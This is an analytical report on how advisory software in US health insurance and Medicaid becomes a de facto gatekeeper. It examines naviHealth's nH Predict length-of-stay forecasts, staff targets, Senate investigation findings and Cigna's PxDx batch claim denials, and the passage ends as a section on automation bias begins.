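# How advisory algorithms become gatekeepers in insurance and benefits decisions

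## How coverage and benefits decisions are made, and where algorithms enter

Health insurers and public benefit agencies decide whether to pay for a treatment, how many hours of home care a disabled person will get, and whether someone still qualifies for help. They now use software in many of these decisions. Most of it is officially advisory, meaning that it produces a recommendation or information and a human decides. An advisory tool becomes a gatekeeper when its output settles the outcome in most cases unless someone makes a special effort to depart from it. The same program can be advisory in one office and a gatekeeper in another, depending on how people use its output. This section starts with American programmes and their vocabulary because the best-documented disputes are American.

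### Who pays, and on what terms

Medicare is the US government's insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. In its older form, Original Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly for each service. According to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit agency, GAO, providers generally submit claims after giving the care, and private contractors process and pay them, examining medical records before payment for only a small percentage. Few services need approval in advance.

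In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare benefits in return for a fixed government payment per member. These plans now cover more than half of Medicare beneficiaries, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). States run Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, under federal rules, and many pay private plans a fixed amount per member to provide the benefits. Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicaid managed care is dominating* reports that in fiscal 2023 nearly three-quarters of Medicaid beneficiaries were in plans that carry the full financial risk, and that the fixed payments had grown from 23.5% of benefit spending in 2010 to 57.3%. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid.

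A plan that receives a fixed payment keeps what it doesn't spend and bears the cost of any overspending. This gives it a legitimate reason to look for waste, which MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a chapter from the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, cites estimates of at $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year across American health care. The same payment also gives the plan a reason to refuse care that a patient needs. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) points out that each denial that survives a challenge spares the payer the cost of an expensive service. Some pressures work against this, since a patient wrongly refused may come back sicker and cost more, members can change plans, and federal rules make Medicare Advantage plans spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement. But these pressures act on a plan's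 totals over years, and only weakly on any one request. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that insurers' incentives pull in both directions. That seems right, and it means that nobody can infer what a tool does from the payer's motives alone. A state agency has no shareholders but is in a similar position, because every hour of home care it grants to one person comes out of a budget that has to serve the others.

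Whatever the terms, the payer must apply a standard, which for medical services is medical necessity. Federal Medicaid law does not define it. Under MACPAC's working definition, the patient must reasonably need the care to identify, treat or prevent a health problem, and the care must belong to a benefit that the programme covers. The word "reasonably" is too vague to decide a case by itself, so payers write or buy detailed criteria. Software can check these criteria far more easily than it can check reasonableness, and most of the software used in coverage decisions enters at this step.

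### One request through an insurer

Suppose a 78-year-old woman in a Medicare Advantage plan breaks her hip. After surgery, her hospital doctor orders a stay in a skilled nursing facility, a form of post-acute care (care that follows a hospital stay). Her plan requires prior authorization, which means it will pay only if it approves the service beforehand. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) distinguishes this check from those made during and after care. When these checks concern medical necessity, they are all called utilization review.

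The hospital sends the plan her records. Software may turn the faxed pages into data, check whether the service needs approval, and compare her details with the plan's criteria. If her details meet the criteria, some plans approve the request without human review. Otherwise, it goes to a reviewer, often a nurse first and then a physician. In Medicare Advantage, a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The plan can also ask for more documents, or approve ten days when the doctor requested twenty, which MACPAC counts as an adverse decision. It can also refuse for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form or an out-of-network facility. Since 2026, a federal rule has given plans seven days to decide a standard request, down from fourteen, which makes automation even more attractive.

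If the plan approves the stay, its staff review the patient's progress while she is in the facility and decide whether to keep paying, a step called concurrent review. When she leaves, the facility files a claim, and the plan checks the billing codes, the coverage and the authorization again.

If the plan refuses at any of these points, it must give notice and a reason. She can appeal to the plan, and a Medicare Advantage plan that upholds its own refusal of a service must forward the case to an independent reviewer. People with private insurance also have a right to outside review, but they must ask for it. Few patients appeal, so the first decision is usually final. KFF found that people with plans from the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, appealed fewer than 1% of their denied claims in 2024.

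### One benefits case

A benefits case differs because the person asks for continuing support rather than a single service. A 45-year-old man with multiple sclerosis might apply to his state's Medicaid programme for help at home with washing, dressing and meals. The agency first decides whether he is eligible. A computer system compares his application with wage records and other government files, and the agency has up to 90 days if it must also judge whether he is disabled. An assessor then visits and uses a standard questionnaire to find out, for example, whether he can get out of bed alone, whether he needs someone to cut up his food, and who else lives in the house. In some states, a formula turns the answers into a category, a budget or a number of weekly hours.

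After the award, the agency rechecks his eligibility, usually once a year. It first checks the data it already holds and, if that is not enough, writes to ask him for documents. An assessor may also repeat the questionnaire. He can lose support because his condition seems to have improved, because the state changed the formula, or because a letter went to an old address.

The agency must normally send a recipient written notice at least ten days before it cuts or ends their support. The recipient can then ask for a fair hearing before an official who took no part in the decision. If they ask before the cut takes effect, their support generally continues until the ruling. If they ask later, the support stops before their appeal is heard.

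### What the tools produce

Vendors tend to describe their products by technique. For the patient it matters more what comes out at the other end.

The simplest output is a rule match, which shows whether a request meets the criteria. MACPAC quotes CMS as describing an algorithm in this setting as a flow chart of if-then statements. For example, if a patient has a certain diagnosis, she should be able to get a certain test. All the states and plans that MACPAC interviewed use some automation, most often rules like these.

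A forecast uses the records of earlier patients to estimate, for example, how many days a 78-year-old woman with a particular fracture will probably need in a nursing facility. nH Predict, a tool now the subject of lawsuits, produces forecasts of this kind. The estimate is an average for patients like her. It does not show what her plan owes her, and somebody has to turn it into a date when payment stops.

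Some programs score requests for approval, and others flag claims for possible fraud or overpayment. In *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, one insurer describes using software from the vendor Cohere. The program looks for patterns in past requests that clinicians had reviewed, estimates the probability that a new request meets medical necessity, and approves it if the probability passes a set threshold. A person chose the threshold, and moving it changes how many requests the program approves, even if no patient's condition has changed. Mello and colleagues warn that a model that learns from an insurer's past decisions will treat wrongful denials as correct answers.

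A care-hours allocation is already in the units of the benefit, whereas a forecast must first be converted into a benefit decision. The formula for the man with multiple sclerosis might return 32 hours a week, and an official who does nothing further has in effect awarded 32 hours. Many such formulas are simple arithmetic on questionnaire answers, and the NAIC survey did not count fixed scorecards and point tables as AI. A count of "AI" can therefore miss tools that matter a great deal to the people they affect.

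Finally, a language model can summarize a patient's file. States told MACPAC that they use generative AI to summarize clinical reviewers' notes when responding to appeals, and to turn unstructured documents into structured data. Even a summary that recommends nothing determines which facts the reviewer sees first, and Mello and colleagues worry that it gives reviewers a preconceived notion of the right answer. KFF notes that hospitals and patients also have generative AI tools for drafting requests and appeal letters.

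Payers stress that their tools approve requests but do not deny them. The states and plans that told MACPAC they automate decisions all said that a human reviews every denial on medical grounds, although one state's system automatically denies requests for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete request. The payers reported this themselves, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. Still, human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If software approves 800 of 1,000 requests, the reviewer sees only the other 200, probably knows that the software did not approve them, and may be reading a summary written by other software.

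### How widely insurers use them

The NAIC survey gives the best count of insurers using AI. Sixteen states surveyed 93 large health insurers in October 2024, with answers due in January 2025, and 84% said they used AI or machine learning. That figure includes uses such as marketing and fraud detection, so we can infer little from it about who gets care. The figures for particular steps are lower and depend on how insurers are counted. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo summarizing the survey for regulators, calculates percentages only among insurers that have or plan to have AI in the area concerned. The figures in Mello and colleagues match the survey only if we also count insurers that expected to start using AI within a year.

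| Area | In use, share of all 93 insurers | In use, share of insurers with AI or plans for it in that area (Humphreys) | In use or due within a year, share of all 93 (Mello and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 19% | 29% | 37% |
| Claims decisions | 33% | 62% | 44% |
| Utilization management | 45% | 70% | 56% |

The last row also needs careful reading, because "utilization management" in this survey includes wellness programmes and efforts to prevent readmissions. Of the 76 insurers that sell individual policies, 54 were using, planning to use or exploring AI for utilization management, but only 14 of those 54 named concurrent review.

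Of the same 76 insurers, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of them were already using it. But only 9 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for denial, and 4 of them were already using it. (The 29 does not match the 18 insurers behind the table's 19%; perhaps respondents read the two questions differently.) The survey does not specify what "review for denial" meant at those four companies, or whether a clinician then read the file.

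The answers are now nearly two years old. *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on a newer index in which 60% of payers had employees using "shadow AI", tools the employer has not approved. If that figure is roughly right, an insurer's own list of its tools will be incomplete.

### Telling an adviser from a gatekeeper

None of these counts shows whether a tool determines decisions. To find out, one has to compare how often the office refuses people when the tool points to refusal with how often it refuses them when the tool does not. The wider the gap, the more closely outcomes follow the tool. A second measure is the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that the human decision-makers depart from.

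Two hypothetical offices, Ashford and Benton, each use the same tool on 1,000 requests. In each office, the tool recommends refusing 200 requests and approving 800. Ashford's staff override 20% of recommendations of each type, while Benton's staff override 1%.

| | Ashford | Benton |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 20% | 1% |
| Refused when the tool points to refusal | 160 of 200 (80%) | 198 of 200 (99%) |
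| Refused when the tool points to approval | 160 of 800 (20%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Gap | 60 points | 98 points |
| Total refused | 320 | 206 |

Benton looks like the office with a gatekeeper even though it is the more generous of the two, because the test measures only who decides, not how harsh the decisions are.

Benton's 1% override rate also doesn't prove that its staff have stopped thinking, since the tool may be right. Suppose a panel of doctors rereads every file and finds the tool wrong in 10 cases. Those could be the same 10 cases in which Benton overrode the tool, which would make all of Benton's decisions correct. At least 190 of Ashford's 200 overrides would be new mistakes. Now suppose the panel instead finds 200 errors, including 40 people whom the tool wrongly marked for refusal. Benton's override rate is still 1%, but it approved only 2 people against the tool's advice, so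 it wrongly refused at least 38 of the 40.

The gap has the same weakness, because a tool and a careful reviewer who both judge well will agree most of the time, even if neither follows the other. Separating agreement from deference requires comparing similar cases that were handled differently. An agency can give some reviewers the file without the tool's output and see whether they refuse as often. Where the tool has a cut-off score, people just above and just below it are nearly alike, so a jump in refusals at that point is hard to explain by differences in their health. The tool's errors can also help show whether reviewers defer to it. A patients' advocate told MACPAC that a coding mistake in one state's prior authorization algorithm led to denials for large numbers of people. This is a single account and the state is not named, but if it is accurate, any human review there did not stop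 the mistake from reaching patients.

The override rate also depends on which recommendations the office counts. An office that reverses 10% of the tool's 200 refusals and none of its 800 approvals has an overall rate of 2%, and it could put either number in its annual report. Anyone assessing the tool should also find out how much work it takes an employee to depart from a recommendation. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, disagreeing clearly requires the "special effort" in the definition of a gatekeeper.

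Outsiders can seldom run these comparisons. MACPAC reports that no study has yet compared denial rates, or rates of wrongful denial, with and without automation, and no federal rule obliges states to ask their Medicaid plans whether they use it. What can usually be established is how the office works around the tool, and five questions bring out most of that:

1. Does the payer use a forecast as a limit, so that the predicted day of recovery becomes the day payment ends?
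2. Is the human review real, with enough time and information to reach a different answer?
3. Does the formula fit the person, or does it leave out something that determines how much care he needs?
4. Does anyone look at the case before benefits stop, or only after the person complains?
5. What is the reviewer paid for, and does that pay rise when the answer is no?

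## Has a forecast become a limit? The nursing-home tool nH Predict

The program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. It has the fullest public record of any forecast that may have become a limit. Its owner, naviHealth, manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2020 naviHealth has belonged to UnitedHealth Group, whose insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, is the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. The evidence comes mainly from two reporters who obtained internal documents, a Senate subcommittee that collected company records, and UnitedHealth's filings in a lawsuit. These accounts largely agree about what the software does but differ on how naviHealth's staff used its output.

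### From a patient's file to a projected date

Care coordinators, most of them nurses or therapists, run nH Predict. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, describe a coordinator using it for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The coordinator entered his diagnoses, then used drop-down menus to answer questions such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. The program also uses the patient's age and living situation. It compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million past patients and projects the patient's needs from theirs. Within minutes it estimated a stay of 17 days for this man.

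According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a brief in the Lokken lawsuit over nH Predict, the tool estimates how much function the patient may regain, how much therapy they will receive, how likely they are to return to hospital, and what help they will need afterwards, as well as the length of stay. Its six-page report also shows where similar patients went when they left.

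Nobody outside naviHealth can check how well nH Predict forecasts. The company told Ross and Herman that the database included other Medicare Advantage members but would not describe its sources further. It also could not cite a peer-reviewed study comparing the projected dates with what happened to patients.

Coordinators run the program while the patient is still in hospital and again on arrival at the nursing facility. naviHealth's stated policy is to wait until the facility's staff have assessed the patient. But Gloria Bent, whose husband was recovering from brain surgery, told a May 2023 hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that a naviHealth coordinator had given her a discharge date before the staff had evaluated him. She said the date was July 4, about three weeks after his arrival. naviHealth later dropped it.

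Accounts also differ on who sees the forecast. UnitedHealth says that facilities, coordinators, patients, families and other caregivers do. But Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients without charge, told the same hearing that she discovered the report only when she requested a client's case file for an appeal before a federal judge. naviHealth told STAT that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, which partly reconciles the two accounts. A family may therefore be told the forecast date without learning that a program produced it.

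### How a stay ends

Medicare pays for a nursing-facility stay, typically for up to 100 days after a hospital admission, as long as the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that in practice only such a facility can provide. This standard does not include a forecast, so a patient who still needs that care on day 30 meets it regardless of the predicted length of stay.

If nH Predict projects a 17-day stay for the 78-year-old woman with the broken hip, her coordinator, by UnitedHealth's account, uses the projection to help choose when to review her case. At each review, the coordinator collects her records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, a physician who works for naviHealth. Only the medical director can refuse more days. If the director refuses, the facility gives her a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, a form whose content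 CMS regulates. Facility staff told Bent that each notice would come two days before payment stopped. The patient can appeal to an outside contractor, and she receives a detailed explanation only if she does. If she loses the appeal and stays, she pays for the uncovered days herself.

Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. Ross and Herman found that nH Predict projected a nursing-home stay of 15 days, until about August 18. UnitedHealthcare's notice ending payment arrived a couple of days later, at four o'clock on a Friday, when staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. She lost two appeals, stayed nearly three months and was billed almost $40,000. A judge then ordered the insurer to pay the bill in full.

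The best-known example involved a different insurer, Security Health Plan, almost a year before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. In June 2019 nH Predict projected a 16.6-day stay for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, and the insurer stopped paying on day 17. STAT's reporting, the hearing record and the subcommittee's later report all give these figures, and the dates and details suggest that they describe the same patient. But Huberty testified that she had seen the pattern repeatedly.

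### naviHealth and its owners

Tom Scully, who had run Medicare under President George W. Bush, founded naviHealth while he was a partner at a private equity firm. He bought a small analytics company called SeniorMetrix for $6 million because, as he later said, "They had an algorithm." naviHealth offered to manage the care of insurers' members for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital, in return for a share of any savings.

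It addressed a real problem. For decades, nursing homes had earned good margins by keeping patients as long as possible. Scully recalled many who stayed 20 days because Medicare's rules allowed it, with the patient owing a daily charge only after day 20. Many experts also think older patients often do better at home.

Scully sold naviHealth to Cardinal Health in 2015 for $410 million. Another private equity firm took it over in 2018 for $1.3 billion, and Optum, UnitedHealth's health services division, bought it in May 2020 in a deal worth $2.5 billion. naviHealth had been doing some work for UnitedHealthcare since July 2019. It also serves Humana and many regional insurers. Ross and Herman estimated that its work could affect more than 15 million people, about half of all Medicare Advantage members.

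Several former employees told them that the program itself was useful. One supported it because it helped patients get home sooner, where the risk of infection is lower. They complained that, after the purchase, managers began to treat the projected date as a target. A former coordinator said, "it became a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences."

### Why an average makes a poor limit

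That change matters even if the program forecasts well. Suppose that patients like the woman with the broken hip need 17 days on average, with a spread (standard deviation) of 6 days, and that their needs follow a symmetrical bell curve. Half of them then need more than 17 days, and about one in six need more than 23. If payment stops for everyone on day 17, the patients who needed longer lose nearly five days of paid care each on average, even though the program forecast the group's average correctly. Real recoveries probably include a few very long ones, for example after an infection or a fall. Fewer than half of the patients would then exceed the average, but those who did would exceed it by more.

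A tolerance of 1% on 17 days is about four hours. With the same spread, only about 2 patients in 100 would finish within four hours of the projection. Recovery varies too much for better forecasting to reach that precision for individual patients, so a payer could reach it only by ending payment on the date the program gave.

The average length of past stays may also be a poor measure of how long patients need care. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay "is not some biological variable". People leave nursing homes because a daughter can take them in, because they cannot afford the daily charge, or because their insurer has stopped paying. Others stay because the payment rules let them. A database of past stays reflects all of these reasons as well as medical need. If a company shortens stays to fit its forecasts and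 then adds those stays to the database, later forecasts will be shorter too. Whether naviHealth does this is not public.

### The staff targets

naviHealth did set a target of 1%, but it did not apply to each patient. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained gave coordinators a goal for 2022 of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the projected days, and for 2023 of less than 1%. The company measured this over a coordinator's patients taken together. If the program projected 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days between them.

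A target for total days allows one patient a long stay if others leave sooner. Suppose ten patients are each projected to stay 17 days, and the coordinator has 171.7 days to work with, 1% more than the projected total. If one patient gets an infection and needs 27 days, the other nine must leave about a day early on average to meet the target.

The coordinator would often miss the target by chance alone. With the spread assumed above and forecasts that are right on average, ten patients would together need more than 171.7 days about 46% of the time. Over 500 patients, roughly a year's work for someone with 25 at a time, they would still exceed the target about one time in four. A coordinator who wanted to meet the target reliably would have to end some stays before the patients were ready.

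The tightening from 3% to 1% may have been less severe than it looks. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, which lowers the total. The 2022 document did not mention them. A staff presentation showed that the coordinators it covered met the target early in 2023, but their patients' stays drifted above it in the summer.

The consequences of missing the target are less certain than the target itself, because the evidence is mostly testimony. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth put her on a performance plan and fired her in 2023 for failing to meet goals that included the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Two other former coordinators, whom Ross and Herman did not name, described similar pressure. Staff who worked there just after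 the purchase recalled that managers questioned whether employees who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. naviHealth replied that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures. It said that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed the target, and that they did not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone.

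The training material is consistent with the former employees' accounts. If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, coordinators were to reply that the projection was based on a comparison with similar patients, adjusted for severity, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. It may have done that, but it also made the person who disagreed with the forecast explain why.

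The timing of a review may have mattered as much as the arguments made in it. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth directed coordinators to schedule reviews so that patients could leave on the exact projected date. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use the tool to help set review dates but remain responsible for the schedule. In both accounts, the forecast influences when someone reviews whether the patient still qualifies. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage that week, but would get another week without having to argue for it if the review were on day 24.

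Patients who won an appeal could soon face another review. One former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request new medical records immediately whenever a patient won, so that the review could start again. Bent received three notices in seven weeks, the last two four days apart. She won two appeals and lost the third. naviHealth told STAT that repeated refusals can have ordinary causes, such as a newly installed ramp that allows the patient to go home, or a disagreement with the contractor's ruling.

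### What the Senate staff found

*Refusal of Recovery*, published in October 2024 by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Over those years its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold, while its rate for all services rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

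| Share of requests refused, 2019 and 2022 | Skilled nursing facilities | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% → 12.6% | 43.6% → 71.4% | 53.7% → 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% → 6.3% | 55.4% → 51.3% | 57.3% → 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8% → 19.7% | 39.3% → 48.1% | 61.7% → 72.5% |

These numbers do not show that nH Predict caused the rise. They count requests for admission, while the dispute over the tool is mainly about stays that insurers cut short. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals, yet refusals rose steeply there too. The report's figures imply that UnitedHealthcare refused about 52,000 more requests in 2022 than in 2019, and about 40% of that increase was for those two kinds of hospital. If UnitedHealth's statement is correct, something other than nH Predict explains at least that part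 of the increase.

The changes in refusal rates only loosely match the dates when insurers began using naviHealth. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing facilities had already tripled by 2020. naviHealth had done some work for the company since 2019, but an internal agenda shows post-acute care moving to naviHealth in March 2021. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its refusal rate for nursing facilities fell slightly. CVS refused a larger share of these requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software. Minutes from 2021 record that a model for approving requests automatically had led to "an increase in adverse determination rate", which the company attributed to evidence that earlier reviews had missed.

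One document, a January 2022 presentation about naviHealth, connects nH Predict with admissions. It describes a coordinator completing nH Predict in the hospital "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that if this meant the tool decided on admissions, the document was wrong. The company later stated in a court brief that coordinators had not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023. This implies they used it before then, though a coordinator could not refuse a request.

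The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that refusal rates changed less at CVS, but that the company focused heavily on how much money refusals saved. The number of post-acute requests that needed approval grew by 57.5% between 2019 and 2022, while membership grew by about 40%. According to an internal presentation, CVS saved more than $660 million in 2018 by refusing Medicare Advantage members' requests for inpatient facilities. In 2019 CVS tested a model that could approve requests automatically, and compared a setting that maximized approvals with one that maximized savings. The approval setting lost money because it approved more requests that CVS staff thought they should refuse. CVS did not use the model for admissions in the years the subcommittee's report covers. In 2021 it introduced a separate AI program to reduce spending on nursing facilities, which it projected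 would save $77.3 million over three years. It ended the program in 2023.

The report does not establish that predictive software played any part in Humana's refusals. The company's refusal rate for long-term care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of those hospitals and gave staff ways to explain refusals. But the rate was unusually low in 2020 because of the pandemic, and it rose by only 7% between 2019 and 2022. An insurer can increase refusals by training staff, without using a forecast.

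### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict refuses care or that the company rewards staff for using it to refuse care. In its 2026 brief, UnitedHealth Group describes the tool as a planning aid. A coordinator who knows roughly when a patient will leave and what she will need has time to arrange home care, order safety equipment or find somewhere else for her to live. The roughly 2,000 coordinators can approve care but not deny it. When a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who have had eight to twelve weeks of training. The medical director reviews the patient's own clinical information against Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company adds that medical directors have never relied on the tool to refuse prior authorization.

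This is one side's legal brief, supported by declarations from two witnesses, and it deserves the same caution as the former employees' accounts. Parts of it are plausible and useful. Discharges do need planning, and a family that hears a date early can prepare.

The claim that medical directors do not rely on the forecast is harder to reconcile with the record. Two days before the refusal in Walter's case, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Huberty testified that medical reviewers often refer to the predicted length of stay. These accounts may describe older practice, and a doctor can mention a number without being guided by it, but they show that the people who made the refusals saw the forecast.

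The forecast could work as a limit even if every medical director ignored it. The 1% target applied to coordinators, who decide which cases to refer and when. Medical directors can rule only on the cases they receive, so if coordinators under pressure refer more patients on day 17, more patients will get a refusal that day. This could happen even if UnitedHealth's account of who signs the refusals is entirely true.

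### Signs to look for

An examiner should begin with the performance goals of the staff who handle the cases, because a payer can describe a forecast as guidance in its manuals and still grade people on how closely they match it. A company measuring the accuracy of its forecasts would treat a patient leaving three days early and one leaving three days late as equal errors, but naviHealth's goal, as Ross and Herman describe it, penalized only the extra days.

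The examiner next compares personnel records with the patients' files to see whether managers excused extra days that the patient's condition justified or held them against the coordinator anyway. A single dismissal settles little because it can have mixed reasons, as in Lynch's case, so the examiner needs the warnings, retraining orders and performance plans for everyone who missed the target. Such records are hard to get. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients suing UnitedHealth allege that the company disciplines or dismisses staff who depart from the tool, and say it refused to search for documents on the subject. UnitedHealth called the request irrelevant and burdensome.

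The most direct evidence of whether the forecast has become a limit is the date coverage ends. According to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, patients and providers in several states noticed that coverage often ended on the predicted day. Testing this requires both the predicted and actual end dates for a large number of stays. The Lokken patients' filing gives only the actual end dates, mostly after 8 to 19 days, so it cannot show whether payment followed the forecast.

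With a spread of 6 days, about 7 stays in 100 should end on the projected day and about 20 within a day of it. If 40 in 100 end on that day, the forecast is almost certainly shaping the outcome. This could be innocent, since families and facilities also plan around a date once they have heard it. If the patients' notes record that a patient could now climb her stairs or had finished her antibiotics, she was probably ready to go. If they show no change except that the projected day had arrived, the payer has probably used the forecast as a limit. A software update offers another test. If the new version projects 14 days for patients who used to get 17, and payment starts to end three days sooner although the patients are no healthier, the date is coming from the program.

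## Is the human review real? Batch denials at Cigna and studies of reviewers

UnitedHealth's main defence of nH Predict is that only a doctor can refuse care. Other payers that use software in coverage decisions give similar assurances, and many states require a doctor to review refusals on medical grounds. This review protects patients only if the doctor has the time and information to disagree with the software, and sometimes does. Internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, show how long its doctors spent on one kind of refusal. Experiments and a software fault in a Pennsylvania county show how reviewers respond to wrong advice.

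### How PxDx works

Cigna calls its process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading*, an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. The patient has already had the test or treatment when the process begins. Cigna keeps a list of certain procedures and the diagnoses for which it will cover each one. When a doctor's bill arrives, software checks its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. If the pair is listed, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim joins a queue, and a Cigna medical director signs off the refusals in batches. The patient gets a letter with that doctor's name on it, stating that the service was not medically necessary.

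Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, developed PxDx with his team after Cigna recruited him in 2010 to look for savings. Refusing a claim through conventional review took a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small bill than to question it. PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014 the company considered adding to PxDx a test that doctors use to look for nerve damage from diabetes and other diseases. It was then paying every claim for the test without review. Cigna added the test after a company presentation estimated that doing so would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than a conventional review would have cost.

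### A hundred hours of doctors' time

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average pace.

Given the average review time, Cigna's doctors could have spent five minutes on at most one denied claim in 250, even if they spent no time on the rest. Spending five minutes on every claim would have taken 25,000 hours, equivalent to about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney told the reporters that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors, which he considered inefficient.

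The doctors also had very little to look at. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and two former Cigna doctors said that the claims didn't even include the patient's gender. Looking longer at the same two codes wouldn't have changed the answer. To reach a different one, a doctor would have had to open the patient's file, and PxDx saved money because nobody did. No override rate has been published, but one former doctor said of the refusals, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", and a doctor working at that speed can't be overriding many.

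One of the refusals went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for the test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

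*ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, a commentary in RACmonitor, objects that coverage should depend on what the doctor knew at the time, not on the test result, and that the value of vitamin D testing is disputed. Both points are fair, so the positive result does not prove the first refusal wrong. But whether this patient's symptoms justified the test is a clinical question, and according to the former employees, nobody at Cigna considered it before refusing coverage.

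### Cigna's reply

In July 2023 Cigna (2023) defended PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. Cigna says that it applies PxDx to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. It says the refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims and do not stop anyone from getting care, since the check comes after treatment. The treating doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code, and a provider in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused claim. Cigna also says that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims, and that PxDx does not involve an algorithm. The software does use a very basic matching rule, but such a rule can settle a claim as firmly as a complicated one.

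Cigna's figures are compatible with the reporters'. If 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, it would have checked about five million in two months, and Cigna would have handled more than 30 million claims of all kinds, which is plausible for a company with 18 million members. The 94% is the share of checked claims that the software approved, and the 1.2 seconds is the average time doctors spent on each of the rest. When ProPublica asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called this "incorrect". It later said that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but did not give a review time or mention opening patients' records.

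Cigna's best argument is that Medicare also rejects claims automatically when the diagnosis code does not fit the procedure. According to ProPublica, however, Medicare's system rejects them as wrongly coded, without making a medical judgement. Cigna could have told van Terheyden that his doctor's code was not on its list, but it told him that his test was medically unnecessary. The denial carried the signature of a doctor who, judging by the time records, had almost certainly not considered his case. Patients have since sued, and Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" when it asked a court to dismiss one of the suits, Kisting-Leung, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

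### Experiments with wrong advice

More time might not have been enough, because people also follow bad advice when they study a case properly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It may lead a person to act on a false alarm, or to fail to act because no alarm sounded.

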